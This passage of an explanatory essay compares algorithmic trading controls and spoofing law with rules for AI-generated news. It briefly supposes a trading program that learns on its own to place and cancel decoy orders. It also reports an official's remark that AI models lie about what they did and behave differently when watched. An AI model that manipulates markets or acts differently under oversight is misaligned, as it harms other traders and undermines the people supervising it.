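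The two reviews don't necessarily conflict. Firms risking their own money have a strong reason to stop bad orders, and ESMA's exercise covered a wider range of firms. The FCA also started with documents the firms had written about themselves, then requested data and held meetings. Neither publication gives the share of faulty orders that the controls would catch.

The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, formal statements that they would make the required improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), released under freedom of information law. It had made no further data requests, but the review was only about a month old at the time.

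FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has found similar problems. Its *Market Access Rule* lists firms with unreasonable capital limits for trading desks and firms that relied on suppliers' controls without understanding them. Some brokers had let a trading venue set their financial limits, although the rule requires brokers to control those limits themselves. Such lists do not show how common these faults are.

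### When nobody intended the manipulation

Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, hired a programmer in 2011 to write software that placed a small order he wanted filled and much larger orders on the other side that he did not want filled. The large orders made other traders think the price was about to move, and when they reacted, the small order went through. The software cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second, then did the same thing in the opposite direction. Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months.

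American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so the cancellations alone did not prove that Coscia was spoofing. Much of the proof came from the design of his program. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys, and the software was designed to cancel them when they were at risk of being filled. A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, in the first criminal trial under the provision, and he received a three-year prison sentence. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2017.

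Suppose a firm trains a program only to make money, and it learns by trial and error that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable. The programmer didn't write a decoy strategy, the owner didn't ask for one, and the program has no intent that a court would recognise. A prosecutor might therefore have nobody to charge, even if the trades were identical to Coscia's.

That could change once someone at the firm notices. If an owner sees the pattern in the logs and keeps the program running, a prosecutor could argue that this shows intent. Surveillance records therefore matter both for detecting abuse and as evidence of what people knew. A manager may prefer not to look, but RTS 6 reduces this risk by requiring firms to search their trading for signs of manipulation, regardless of intent.

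Civil rules leave a smaller gap. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept, prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can apply that test to a program's orders without proving anyone's intent. It can also penalise weak controls, as American and British regulators did with Knight and Citigroup. So the firm that owns the learning program could still face a large fine even if nobody goes to prison.

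Tacit collusion is harder to fit into either kind of law, because the programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations made no agreement and sent no false orders. Regulators would also struggle to remedy it, since they could hardly order a firm to trade more aggressively.

If an algorithm has learned to manipulate markets, testing is the best opportunity to find out before anyone is affected. But the FCA found that some firms' tests focused on whether an algorithm worked, and that the firms considered misconduct more thoroughly in surveillance after trading. This approach makes some sense for an algorithm with fixed rules, because a reviewer can read them. If a program learns its own strategy, the firm would need to search for manipulation in simulated trading before live trading begins.

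### Whether a person has to approve each action

In June 2026, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for all the agents' actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) describes this as a change after years of officials insisting that existing frameworks were enough.

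For trading, it changes less than it seems to, because neither RTS 6 nor the American market access rule has ever required a person to approve each order. The bigger change may be in payments, where people have usually completed the transaction themselves. The Hong Kong outlet now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* reports that Breeden also said a human must be responsible for AI models, which she compared to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching.

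Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms told the Bank of England that agentic AI challenges the idea of a human in the loop. They also argued that compliance staff can't be expected to understand the inner workings of complex models. ESMA, by contrast, reads RTS 6 as requiring firms to be able to explain their algorithms, including how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

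The disagreement depends partly on what counts as an explanation. RTS 6 requires "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate. A compliance officer could meet that standard by knowing an agent's inputs, what it may trade and how it behaved in tests, without being able to trace a decision through the model. But the FCA's review showed that some compliance staff lacked even this kind of knowledge about ordinary algorithms. Firms also have an interest in a looser standard, since it would let them use more powerful models with less work.

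### Market-wide kill switches

Breeden said the Bank was exploring guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

The switches that firms already have cancel only their own orders. A market-wide switch that stopped all trading would be a circuit breaker with a different trigger, and someone would have to decide within minutes that AI was to blame. To stop only AI agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them, and the codes in European reports don't show that. A selective switch would also remove the agents that were buying, just as firms' automatic halts removed buyers in May 2010.

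In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), the Bank's advisers from finance, technology and universities discussed how agents may act too fast for the usual ways of escalating a problem. Some questioned whether a kill switch could unintentionally disrupt critical functions. For example, if a bank used one AI system both to hedge its holdings and to screen payments for fraud, switching it off to stop bad trades would also leave payments unscreened or unpaid.

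RTS 6 already addresses this problem for individual firms. They must be able to shut down a trading algorithm without creating disorderly conditions, and they need other arrangements for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. No equivalent exists for a whole market. A switch that stops agents from opening new positions but lets them close existing ones might do less damage than a full shutdown, although a crash also involves a rush to close positions.

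### The Treasury Committee, and supervisors' own use of AI

In October 2025, Hall told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that if the Bank saw a problem with AI, it would tend to raise its concerns with the firms involved and then with regulators. In January 2026, the committee criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that it said risked serious harm. It called for stress tests based on AI scenarios, and for FCA guidance by the end of the year on what senior managers must do to avoid liability for harm caused by AI.

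The Bank set out its work on AI in a letter to the committee on 1 April, and Breeden later cited the letter as evidence of a considerable programme. The Bank could also point to the firms at its roundtables, which saw no need for more detailed rules, but their view deserves limited weight because they would have to follow any new rules. By the summer, however, officials had moved towards the committee's position. Salem (2026), in *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, regards the Mills Review in July as a move away from a hands-off approach to AI agents that make financial decisions.

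Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA will act on failings it has found in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. Lawyers benefit when clients expect a crackdown, and the figure covers financial services as a whole rather than trading.

Supervisors are also automating some of their own work. The FCA plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more supervision and intervenes sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. Breeden suggests that central banks could use a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system, to study how its members interact.

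The FCA's trading review covered ten firms, but software could greatly widen inspections by reading every firm's yearly self-assessment. However, firms can use LLMs to write those assessments, and a fluent description of a control is no evidence that it works. The regulator would also need its own staff to check what the software missed, a problem firms already have.

### The EU's label for AI-written text

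The EU's AI Act covers both trading and news, but lightly. ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though the list is open to yearly review. Under Article 50(4), the main provision for news, anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI.

The exception is broad. A publisher need not disclose anything if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Both conditions must hold, so the exception doesn't cover an article on an anonymous website just because someone read it, or unchecked text in a well-known newspaper.

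This rule would not have required a label on CNET's error-prone explainers, because editors had reviewed them, though it probably would have required one on the Chicago Sun-Times reading list, which nobody checked. The Act doesn't specify how thorough a review has to be, so an editor who spends 20 seconds on each article could arguably comply.

Most template stories fall outside the duty because the Act's definition of an AI system, according to its recitals, excludes software that only follows rules written by people. RTS 6, by contrast, covers even the simplest trading algorithm, since a simple program can also send a disastrous order.

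The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving AI developers more time to meet a related duty to mark their systems' output in machine-readable form, but it proposed no extra time for publishers. A first draft of a voluntary code of practice asked publishers that rely on the exception to record who reviewed the text and when. This record would be the closest equivalent in European news to the log of who approved a trading algorithm.

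### American bills and the law of defamation

A bill introduced in New York in February 2026 would go further than EU rules. It would require publishers to label news substantially produced by generative AI, have a person with editorial control review it before publication, and tell their journalists how they use AI. Unions representing journalists and other media workers support the bill.

The First Amendment is a serious obstacle to requiring labels or human review. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, because it interfered with editors' choice of what to publish. Supporters of labels could answer that a factual line about how an article was made is a much smaller burden. Compulsory human review would be harder to defend, because it regulates how a newspaper prepares its articles, not only what it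 tells readers about them.

Defamation law applies after publication and also raises a problem of intent. In the United States, public officials and public figures can win only if the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts have interpreted recklessness as having serious doubts about the statement. An LLM has no doubts in the legal sense, and an editor who never read the article had none about its contents. Taken literally, the rule could give more protection to a publisher that checks nothing than to one whose editor had doubts and published anyway. A claimant would probably argue that it is reckless to publish unread text from a tool known to invent quotations. Private individuals generally need to show only carelessness.

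Under English law, a newspaper can be liable for a defamatory statement even if it didn't intend to refer to the claimant. It has a defence if it reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest, but it would struggle to show any belief about an article that nobody at the paper had read before publication.

In both countries, defamation covers only statements that damage someone's reputation. The invented quotations in Ars Technica might give the person misquoted grounds for complaint, depending on their content. CNET's wrong figure for savings interest harmed readers without defaming anyone. A trading firm's duty to prevent erroneous orders is not limited to errors that cause a particular kind of harm.

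### Press codes and union contracts

Press codes fill some of that gap. The Editors' Code, which most large British newspapers have agreed to follow, requires publishers to take care not to print inaccurate information and to correct significant errors promptly and with due prominence, whether a reporter or an LLM made them. Under the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders launched with other groups in 2023, media outlets are accountable for everything they publish and should be open about their use of AI.

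Press codes avoid state control, but a publisher can choose not to join, and the system depends on someone noticing an error and complaining. An inspector visiting a trading firm can find a missing limit before it does harm, whereas a press regulator normally starts with a published article.

Union contracts can apply before a newsroom introduces an AI tool. The contract at Politico, an American political news company, requires 60 days' notice before the company introduces AI that materially affects journalists' work. It also requires human oversight of AI used to gather news. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken these terms. One of the two disputed products published live AI summaries of political events in 2024, and the other generated reports for subscribers.

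A contract like this lets newsroom staff enforce human review without involving the government. But it protects readers only indirectly, and it doesn't help at non-union papers or at sites with no journalists. A union may also bargain mainly over jobs, so it could oppose a reliable tool or accept an unreliable one in exchange for higher pay.

### Which trading controls newsrooms could use

| | Trading | News |
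|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a failure | The firm, and in Britain a named senior manager | The publisher |
| Finding the program responsible | Codes and order records | The newsroom's own records, if it keeps any |
| Check before release | Automatic limits, required by law | Editors' review, which also removes the EU's duty to label |
| Stopping a fault | Kill switches and circuit breakers | Withdrawing the article, though copies may remain |
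| Who can inspect | Regulators, at any time | Courts, usually after a claim |
| Repair | Fines, compensation and sometimes cancelled trades | Corrections and damages |

Several trading controls would work in a newsroom without any new law. Publishing software could record which tool and version produced a passage, who changed it and who approved it. After an error, the publisher could use that record to find every other article with the same fault. The software could also block any quotation that doesn't match a stored transcript or document, which would be a firmer safeguard than Ars Technica's written ban.

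The limit on repeated execution suits template stories well. If a program is due to publish 600 local articles, it could pause after the first 20 until an editor had read some of them. A faulty rule would spoil at most 20 articles before someone had a chance to find it. A news agency could also have a kill switch that withdraws every article made from one template and sends a correction to all its customers.

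Other trading controls rely on data that newsrooms don't have. A price collar works because the exchange knows the current price, but no number measures how far a sentence is from the truth. An automatic filter for unusual claims would block real scoops along with invented ones, and a surprising report may be the most valuable one a newspaper prints.

Press freedom rules out most of the rest. If officials could demand a newsroom's logs at any time, they might identify confidential sources. If they had to approve whoever authorises a writing program, they could reject an editor they disliked. A government with a circuit breaker for news could use it to stop coverage of a scandal. Courts in the United States and Europe are very reluctant to let governments block publication in advance. Editors, press councils and unions would therefore have to run most of these controls themselves, and publishers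 with the worst practices are the least likely to adopt them voluntarily.

Regulators have more freedom where trading programs act on news, because they can put the duty on the trading firm. They could require firms to record which news items their programs acted on, and to limit how much a program may trade on a report that no independent source has confirmed. Firms could ask their news feed suppliers to mark whether a person had checked each item. Publishers could still sell unchecked text, but firms could set their programs to rely on it less.
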